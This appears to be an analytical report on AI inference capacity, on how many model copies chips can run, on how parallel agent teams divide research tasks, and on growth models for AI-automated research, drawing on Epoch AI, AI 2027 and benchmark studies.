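An input 16 times as long cuts the output by a factor of 40. The model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the input length. In the ideal formula, the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck drops from about 870 to 130 when the input grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. The first row of the table is therefore a poor guide to how many agents the chips could run.

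However, the last row may be too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treated each request as new. An agent typically resends the same record with a little added, so a provider that has kept the cache can skip most of the prefill. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, come from cached prompts.

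Keeping caches uses a lot of memory. At 128,000 tokens, a Kimi K2.6 cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900. If the rack had to process every input from scratch, it could run only about 240 copies, based on Epoch AI's estimate. The real number for agents is probably between the two and depends on how much earlier input they can reuse. Copies also run slowly when the memory is full. Reading all of it once takes 23 milliseconds at the advertised bandwidth and 78 at the corrected one. At the corrected bandwidth, each copy generates only 13 tokens per second unless speculative decoding produces several tokens per pass.

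Measurements of actual agent workloads have since become available. AgentPerf, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for output speed and time to first token. It uses DeepSeek V4 Pro to replay recorded coding sessions, with simulated tool calls that pause the sessions for a median of one second. According to NVIDIA, requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000, and the speed targets include 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent.

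In the first round, a GB300 rack ran 57.5 agents per chip, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The H200, an older Nvidia chip, ran only 1.4. The GB300 result works out to about 4,100 agents per rack, and Epoch AI's worldwide estimate for 25,000-token requests implies about 4,400. The match is partly luck, since the two figures involve different models, speeds and amounts of cache reuse, but it suggests that a GB300 rack can run thousands of agents on a model of this kind.

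### How fast capacity is growing

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Total arithmetic capacity was growing at that rate and total memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1, and in the long run the slower-growing of the two limits capacity. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a similar rate of 3.3 times a year for total computing capacity since 2022. A developer that kept a constant share of the world's chips would double its number of copies about every seven months without reducing the computation its model needs, though demand for tokens has grown even faster.

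A newer estimate, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is higher. Li found that capacity for agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while eight-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. The estimate uses an index from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, the index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process.

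Most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only half of the peak arithmetic. By the index, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. Another gain that large is unlikely, because the next generation, Vera Rubin, adds only a further factor of 2.2. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 also added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. For the next few years, growth of 3.4 times a year looks like a safer assumption than 4.6. The index also overstates what chips deliver in practice. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

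### From training a model to running many copies

A stock of chips large enough to train a leading model can also run a great many copies of it. During training, the chips run the model on trillions of tokens within a few months, and for each token they also compute how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. If the same chips only run the model, they can process about three times as many tokens per second as in training.

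Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. The chips process 2.3 million tokens per second during training and could process about 6.9 million per second when running the trained model. That is enough to run about 140,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. The size of the model doesn't matter, because the number of chips needed for training and for running grows in the same proportion.

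The essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives the general formula. Take a model with p weights, trained for N seconds on m tokens per weight. If processing one token takes k × p operations, training takes 3 × k × p for each of m × p tokens. Dividing the total by N gives the operations per second that the chips can perform, and dividing again by k × p gives:

**tokens per second = 3 × m × p ÷ N**

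A developer that trains a larger model therefore ends up with enough chips to run more copies of it, as long as the number of training tokens grows with the number of weights. The essay uses m = 20, from the Chinchilla scaling laws, a widely used rule for dividing training compute between weights and data. It applies this value to a hypothetical year-long training run on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time of writing, when GPT-4 was new. The resulting model would have about 11 trillion weights, and the same chips could produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second.

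The formula includes only arithmetic, and writing text uses a chip's arithmetic much less efficiently than training does. The essay assumes that chips achieve half their peak arithmetic in both. For OpenAI's inference, Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% of peak, which would reduce the number of copies by a factor of 1.7 to 10. The argument also depends on models needing a lot of training data. If a new method let a model learn the same things from a hundredth of the tokens, a developer could train it with far fewer chips, and those chips could run far fewer copies. The developer would need additional chips to run as many copies as before. Even with today's methods, a developer can use all its training chips to run copies only if it postpones its next training run.

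In an analysis of this "train once, deploy many" property, Epoch AI estimates that developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run one instance. An instance here is a set of chips that holds the weights, and it can serve a whole batch of copies. The analysis also asks what a developer gains by doubling all its computing power. Write I for the computation that goes into running a model and T for the computation that goes into training it. The argument then rests on two premises. Output doubles when the developer runs twice as many copies, and a developer can replace training computation with running computation, or the reverse, at a steady rate c. Thinking longer or choosing the best of many attempts can make up for less training, for example, while training a small model for longer makes it cheaper to run. It follows that:

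**output is proportional to I × T^c**

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If so, doubling both kinds of computation quadruples output, because the developer gets twice as many copies and each does twice as much with the same computation. The exchange works only over a few orders of magnitude, so the gains can't continue forever. The premise that twice the copies produce twice the output is more doubtful. It's reasonable for a company that answers separate customer requests, but many research tasks depend on one another.

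### From copies to human equivalents

Estimating how many workers the copies equal requires more assumptions than counting the copies. Epoch AI made such an estimate for OpenAI's chips in 2025. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which Epoch AI estimated could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. Usage data suggested about 20 trillion. Dividing a combined estimate of 19 trillion by the 240,000 tokens that a person "thinks" in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of METR's software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model could do at all.

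Another method starts from an estimate of the brain's computing power. If a human brain performs a quadrillion operations per second, the same chips would match about 100,000 people, which is about 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's central estimate.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count the hours that AI agents could work and set aside the quality of that work. They projected how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, converted it into GB300-equivalents, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The choice of model changes the count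 by a factor of 11 to 58, about as much as two to three years of growth in capacity at 3.4 times a year.

The best-known figures for AI research come from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might come to automate its own development. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use its estimate of 200,000 copies, each as good as the best human researcher and 50 times as fast, for a thought experiment about companies with faster and slower staff. The arithmetic goes like this:

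1. A leading company has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and uses a fifth of them to run AI researchers, which leaves 2 million.
2. One copy at 50 times human speed needs about 10 H100s, so the company can run 200,000 copies.
3. At equal quality, 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed do the work of 10 million researchers, or one for every fifth of an H100.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This would use 6% of the company's computing power, and the copies would run mostly on specialised inference chips.

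| Estimate | Computing power | Copies | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | not estimated | 7 million |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 2 million H100s | 200,000 at 50× speed | 10 million |
| Dean, end of 2027 | about 1 million H100-equivalents | 1 million at 50× speed | 50 million |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | all AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 33–171 million | 140–700 million, by hours alone |

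### Which steps are guesses

The number of chips is the best-supported input to the AI 2027 figures. Dean calls his forecasts of chip production and distribution uncertain but informed, and says what follows them depends far more on the scenario's rapid progress. The figure of 10 H100s per fast copy is a guess about a model that did not yet exist, and it assumes further progress in making models need less computation to run. At human speed, it works out to a fifth of an H100, which is within Greenblatt and Lifland's range for the brain of a tenth of an H100 to a whole one. That makes the guess plausible, but an AI researcher need not use as much computation as a brain. The company also chooses what share of its chips to use for running AI researchers, and a larger share leaves fewer chips for experiments.

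According to Greenblatt and Lifland, the factor of 50 combines speed with a factor of 3 for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination and for handing easy tasks to weaker models. Multiplying the result by 4.2 for nights and weekends, as Li and Bye do with their agents, would count the same hours twice. Without the factor of 3, a copy has to work at most 17 times as fast as a person. If a person thinks at 380 words per minute, that takes about 140 tokens per second, which existing speed tiers offer. But if a researcher's work needs as many tokens as METR's software tasks did with GPT-5, it takes between 470 and 4,700 tokens per second, and the upper end is far beyond any speed on sale.

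Greenblatt and Lifland also leave out the throughput gained by running copies more slowly. They equate one copy at 50 times human speed with 50 copies at human speed, but slower copies can share larger batches, so the same 10 H100s would probably run considerably more than 50 copies at human speed.

Dean's forecast can be checked against Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity. He equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, or about 660 tokens, so a million copies would write 660 million tokens per second. In his forecast, they would use around 1% of the world's computing power. If Epoch AI's figures for Blackwell chips grow 3.4 times a year until the end of 2027, 1% of the total will be 2.3 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs and 58 million with 128,000-token inputs. The forecast would therefore be easy to meet if the copies worked with short texts, but more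 than ten times too high if they worked with long ones on a Kimi-sized model. Research agents are likely to need long contexts. The check is rough because it leaves out older chips, cache reuse and the extra computing power that fast copies need.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of labour

Token counts include a lot of rereading. On a seven-day average in August 2026, OpenRouter's agents used 7.3 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion for human users, but most of the agents' tokens came from text that the model had already processed. Tom's Hardware also cites a consultancy where old conversation made up 96% of the input to its own coding agents. Agents send their record again at each step, so an agent that takes 50 small steps uses more tokens than one that does the same job in ten larger steps.

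Counting only output tokens removes this problem but still gives wrong answers the same weight as right ones. It also makes progress look like a loss of labour, because a better model often needs fewer tokens for the same task. If a new model writes half as many tokens per task, the same chips finish twice as many tasks but produce the same number of tokens per day. An analyst who kept using the old number of tokens per working day would miss the improvement.

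*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* predicts that this gap between tokens and useful thought will be large when AI first does more for AI research than people do. AI would produce so many tokens that the average one could contribute much less than a second of a human researcher's thinking. The research would come from long chains of reasoning, from splitting problems into small parts, and from generating many solutions and keeping the best. The essay acknowledges that this assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will do most of the research until models become good enough, and the number of copies will matter little before then.

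Recent tests suggest that quality still limits how far copies can replace employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Epoch AI gave its own work tasks to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for an employee. For work of that kind, a rack that can run thousands of agents is not yet equivalent to thousands of employees, although the agents may still save the people who direct them a good deal of time.

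## How parallel agents share a task and where adding more stops helping

A developer with enough chips to run thousands of copies of a model has to decide what each copy should do. It can give them all the same task and keep the best result, have one agent divide the task and assign the parts, or let a group of agents work on the same files for days, as a team of programmers would.

### Independent attempts at the same task

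Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

At a success rate of 5%, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, and running them all at once takes no longer than running one. A single copy that retried after each failure, stopping at its first success or after 50 tries, would make 18.5 attempts on average. Running all 50 at once therefore costs 2.7 times as much but finishes about 18 times sooner.

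Researchers have used this method, called repeated sampling or best-of-N, since at least 2021. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that drawing more answers from a fixed model and keeping the best one steadily improves performance, according to *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but the developer still has to find the right answer. That is easy for a proof that a computer can check. But suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and the check accepts every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. Fifty attempts then produce an average of 2.5 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones that pass, so an answer picked at random from those that pass is right only about half the time. More attempts don't improve those odds, because both numbers grow at the same rate.

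Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts on half the tasks and never on the other half, for an average of 5%. Fifty attempts per task would solve about half of the tasks, and further attempts would add almost nothing. If the model instead had a 5% chance of success on every task, fifty attempts would solve about 92% of them. The economist Phil Trammell expects this overlap in failures to matter for research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell writes that even if every copy of a model were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make copies more varied than human teams,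 but considers today's copies much less varied than those teams.

On many research tasks an attempt gets a score, such as the running time of a program, and the developer wants the highest one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is:

**expected best score = μ + σ × a(N)**

Here a(N) is 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from ten attempts to 100 therefore raises the best score by about one standard deviation, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only about three quarters of one.

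Wang and colleagues ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 long tasks, including writing formal proofs, attacking a web browser and writing fast programs for AI chips. The agents used the small open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each worked for 12 hours and could call an automatic scorer at any time. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that the full group achieved. Fifty agents achieved 81% to 100%, so the remaining fifty or so added at most 19%.

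### A lead agent with subagents

A lead agent can plan the work, write instructions for several subagents and combine their reports. Each subagent has its own context, so together they can read much more than one copy could fit in its context.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind for searching the web. Claude Opus 4 led subagents that ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, and the group scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the search among the subagents and the group found the answers, while a single agent searched step by step and failed.

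The group also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the group costs nearly four times as much as one agent. In a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than the division of labour, although a single agent would have had trouble fitting that many into its context.

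To separate the two, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave single agents and teams the same total budget of reasoning steps. It tested 260 combinations of model, type of task and team structure, with up to four agents per team. In some teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. In others, they reported to a lead agent, debated with each other, or did both. The table compares the best and worst of these structures with a single agent.

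| Tasks | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all teams and tasks, teams performed 0.3% worse than a single agent. They did well on financial questions because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news or business operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did work that the task required.

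Teams whose agents worked alone did worst overall. This is compatible with the results on repeated sampling, because the program in this study joined the agents' outputs together and never picked the best one, so the teams could not benefit from a lucky attempt.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that a team stops being worthwhile once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This is only a rule of thumb, because their statistical model explains just 37% of the variation in performance on combinations it was not fitted to. Their fixed budget is also stricter than the conditions facing a developer that wants to save time and has enough spare chips to give every agent the full budget.

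The models in that study went up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since made subagents a standard feature. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* introduced an "ultra mode" that uses subagents to speed up complex work. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested whether subagents help OpenAI's Codex write better programs. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, in which an agent must build an entire program or library, and scored the results with hidden tests. Subagents raised the share of tests passed by about one to five percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

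The gain was larger on hard tasks from one of the benchmarks, where the agent could run the original program and compare its own version with it. On one such task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. Lyu and colleagues then added a short instruction for the single agent to probe the original program thoroughly before writing its own, and it passed 75% at a fraction of the cost of using subagents. The single agent had mostly been stopping too early. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two percentage points.

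Another advantage of subagents is that each starts with an empty context. In runs of up to 20 hours of agent time, a single agent with a long history kept making small edits to the same code with little effect. When Lyu and colleagues handed its code to a series of new sessions, early progress was faster in every comparison. A developer can get this benefit without running agents in parallel.

### Teams that share files

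Some groups work without a lead agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a simple routine that every agent repeated:

1. The agent claims a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control software makes the second one choose another.
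2. It works on its own copy of the code, merges in what the others have changed, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
3. A new session starts with an empty context and finds its bearings from notes that earlier sessions left behind.

After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. However, the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even when all of GCC's optimisations were turned off.

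As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel, however, was a single large task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents got no further than one would have. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler, so that each agent met different bugs in different files. The solution depended on a human's idea and an existing compiler known to be correct. A research project on an unsolved problem would have nothing comparable to check against. Carlini didn't repeat the project with fewer agents, so it is unclear how much time the other 15 saved.

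### What happens as the number of agents grows

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much progress each group makes. Fixing the period matters because improvements usually get harder to find as a project goes on, and in a longer experiment that effect would be hard to separate from the inefficiency of working in parallel.

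Wang and colleagues come close to this in their tests of groups of up to 100 agents. They ran both independent agents and teams whose members could post and read notes on a shared forum throughout the 12 hours. Teams had no manager, and each team's score was the best result of any member. The researchers could run 100 agents separately, as ten teams of ten, or as one team.

On one task, sorting the nodes of a network into categories, single agents scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula for the best score then predicts:

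- best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams' predicted advantage was 13%, and their measured advantage was 17%. Sharing notes raised the average by more than the teams lost from having fewer attempts to choose from. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it would need a much higher average to compete. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried such large teams, the average dropped as teams grew from 64 to 100 members. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

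Across the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 independent agents, and they won on ten tasks. The largest gain came on a difficult mathematical formalisation, where the best score rose from 19.0 to 54.8 out of 100. The bell-curve formula is only a rough guide, since it predicted the wrong winner on three tasks. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams perform worse, though a larger model might manage better than Qwen3.8-27B.

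Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with adding time. On the network task, letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised the average score by only 0.7 points. Having two agents work together for six hours, which used the same number of agent-hours, raised it by 5.4 points. The pair did better because it could pursue two approaches, while a lone agent tended to get stuck on one.

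Smaller studies also find early gains followed by a plateau. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, by 21% on a programming-contest problem. They brought no gain on the fourth task, training a small language model, which was the closest to AI research. In the second half of the run on the contest problem, the average best score rose by only 1.2%. Letting the agents communicate didn't prevent the plateau. On another problem, a team whose agents periodically discarded their history finished 15% ahead of ordinary parallel agents, which fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues about fresh contexts.

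*AIRA_2* (2026) reports 72-hour runs of an AI research system with one, two, four and eight subagents. The paper fits one formula for performance to all the runs, so that a developer can choose between running many agents for a short time and a few for longer. In this formula, extra agents add less when the run is already long. The formula also assumes that the score approaches perfect as the number of agents grows without limit, and data from at most eight subagents can't test this. The falling scores of the 100-agent teams are a reason to doubt the assumption for agents that work together.

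### The search of DNA databases by 950 agents

Hundreds of agents are easier to use when the task consists of many separate items. Anthropic announced the result of such a search in September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Its biologists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidates, narrowed these to 20 and wrote a report on each.

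One agent had noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then examined the agent's find in the laboratory, but its function was still unknown when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic estimates that this type of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News.

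The search was smaller than the number of agents suggests. Goel reports 210 million tokens in total, about a tenth of what Carlini's 16 agents used on the compiler. That is 220,000 tokens per agent, or three per second if all the agents ran for the full 21 hours. Agents normally use tokens many times faster than that, so these must have spent most of the time waiting or not running.

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the discovery was new. He told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre and his colleagues had studied these enzymes for four years and had shared drafts and results with Claude as they worked. Anthropic replied that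 it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work, and he did not accuse it of doing so. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the words "autonomous discovery" suggest. If so, the 21 hours cover only the last part of the work, and comparing them with a scientist's weeks or months exaggerates the time saved. Adding more agents also can't prevent this kind of duplication. The agent that found the pattern searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions, but such searches don't turn up unpublished results.

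### Where the extra work goes

Agents with vague instructions often do the same work twice. When Anthropic's lead agent told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Kim and colleagues estimate that between 41% and 50% of the subtasks in their teams were performed by more than one agent. A little repetition can catch mistakes, but they found this benefit small. Trammell points out that duplication is especially wasteful in research, because a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing, whereas a second car factory doubles output.

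Agents have to communicate to avoid duplicating each other's work, and communication uses tokens and time. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to exchange information, which is 28 pairs for eight agents and 496 for 32. The teams that Kim and colleagues studied needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to match its performance. Teams that combined a lead agent with discussion among the others needed the most tokens.

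Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between one and 32 agents build web applications and counted the tokens used. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they describe as the efficient team size. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to build each application. Eight agents would be the best choice only if they finished sooner or did better work, which tokens per agent do not measure.

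Conflicting changes are mainly a problem for agents that write to the same files. Carlini's agents frequently had to merge conflicting versions and usually managed, but towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had to add automatic tests for every change. Lyu and colleagues found that programs written with subagents had more files and shorter functions, which makes conflicts less likely. But dividing two closely interdependent parts of a program between agents could break the code.

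Steps that must be done in order limit how much a team can speed up by working in parallel, as Amdahl's law describes. *AutoScientists* (2026) measured this with a fixed team of agents that trained small language models. Running experiments in parallel on four chips instead of one cut the average time per experiment by a factor of 2.18. Training took only a few minutes, and the time agents spent on reasoning and on reading and writing files did not shrink. The paper also projects that, if agents worked fully in parallel, two would need about 26 rounds of work, four would need ten, and nine would need eight. Going from four agents to nine would save only a fifth of the time.

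At the end, an agent or a person has to collect and check the results. Anthropic's lead agent waited for every subagent in a batch before continuing, so one slow search could hold up the group. If each search has a 10% chance of being slow, a group of ten will have at least one slow search 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied wasted work by 17.2 when agents worked independently, but by only 4.4 when a lead agent checked their results. The effect on final answers was much smaller, with teams failing at most about 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

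When very many agents work at once, the hardware that tests their work can become the bottleneck. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that runs more than a thousand agent sessions at once and measures the programs they write on GPUs. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, even though the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time, because each request reserved a GPU while its program was still being prepared on a CPU. After the developers moved the preparation outside the reserved time and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same GPUs. Adding more agents before these changes would probably just have made the queue longer.

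### Tokens spent and time saved

Parallel agents can save a lot of time when they can explore separately and pool what they learn. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to work out how a robot can make toast and then write a program for it. Four agents running Claude Code, each with its own practice environment, finished in 4.9 hours and scored 92.2. A single agent was allowed more practice but took 13.7 hours, 2.8 times as long, and scored 63.3. With Codex, two agents took 9.2 hours to match the score that one agent reached in 14.2 hours, a speedup of 1.5. Both comparisons used the same single task.

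Developers can pay for more speed by using subagents or a faster tier of a model. Anthropic cut the time for complex web research by up to 90%, a tenfold speedup, with a system of subagents that uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast tier, at six times the standard price, makes tasks with many tool calls less than six times as fast. For research that divides easily, subagents seem to be better value. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because 90% was the best case and part of the saving came from letting each subagent use several tools at once, which a single agent could also do.

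For building software, a speed tier is usually a safer choice than adding subagents. Claude's current fast mode only doubles the price and keeps the same quality. The subagents in the study by Lyu and colleagues cost more than that and improved the average program only slightly. A developer could also use both, running the subagents at standard speed and paying for a fast lead agent, since the subagents often wait for it.

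How much extra agents help also depends on the model. A team of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Wang and colleagues compared five GPT-5.6 Sol agents with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy, and the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On the mathematical formalisation task, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 and the five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied little from run to run, so extra attempts added little, while the best Qwen result kept improving as the number of teams grew. Using many teams this way requires an automatic scorer to pick out the best of the 80 agents' results. Without one, a person would have to compare them, which could easily take more time than the agents saved.

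## How research speeds up with more researchers and with faster ones

Tests of agent teams cover one task at a time and last hours or weeks. To estimate how a hundred times more AI labour would affect a whole field over several years, economists mostly start from an equation Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The standard growth model

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reviews the equation and its uses. With E for research effort, it reads:

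**progress per year = δ × E^λ × A^(1 − β)**

A is the level of technology, for example how much useful work AI software gets out of a given chip. E counts researchers of equal ability, and δ is a constant that stands for the productivity of each. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

**growth rate = δ × E^λ ÷ A^β**

The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress in the same time. Economists usually assume a lower value, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate the rest. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by 62%.

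The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as a field advances. At β = 1, a doubling of technology halves the growth rate if research effort stays the same. With λ = 0.7, restoring the old growth rate would take 2.7 times as many researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. The paper also estimates that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months.

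The ratio of λ to β is much easier to estimate from growth statistics than either number alone. If effort grows at a steady rate g, technology eventually grows at a rate of λ × g ÷ β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 4% annual growth in researchers and 1.25% annual growth in economy-wide productivity. Those rates fit λ = 1 with β = 3.2 and λ = 0.7 with β = 2.24 equally well. The choice between these pairs hardly matters while effort grows by a few percent a year, but if AI suddenly multiplied effort by 100, growth would become 100 times as fast with λ = 1 and 25 times as fast with λ = 0.7.

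### More copies against faster copies

Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the penalty gets worse as the workforce grows. They use an exponent of 0.7 for a company that goes from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one that goes from 4,000 to 200,000:

- 5 times the staff: 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 times the output
- 50 times the staff: 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2 times the output

If the exponent had stayed at 0.7, the larger expansion would have brought 15.5 times the output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with a reason why the exponent might fall: a growing workforce can split up the easily divided tasks first, so researchers added later have to work on tasks that divide less well.

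Faster thinking escapes this penalty. If every member of a team of 100 thinks 50 times as fast, the team still has 100 members, with no more duplicated work and no more colleagues to keep informed than before. Each person also has the previous result in hand before starting the next step. As long as nobody has to wait for anything else, speed multiplies the pace directly:

**pace of research = speed × copies^λ**

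By this formula, 50 times the speed yields 50 times the progress, while 50 times the copies yields 3.2 times the progress at λ = 0.3. But speed also costs more. At list prices, one copy of GPT-6 Astra on the Ultrafast tier runs at six times the standard speed and costs as much per minute as 36 standard copies. Those 36 copies would also yield six times the progress at λ = 0.5, since 36^0.5 is 6, so speed is the better buy only when λ is below 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode runs at 2.5 times the standard speed for the price of five standard copies, which puts the break-even λ at 0.57. A developer that owns its chips faces different costs, but the same calculation applies.

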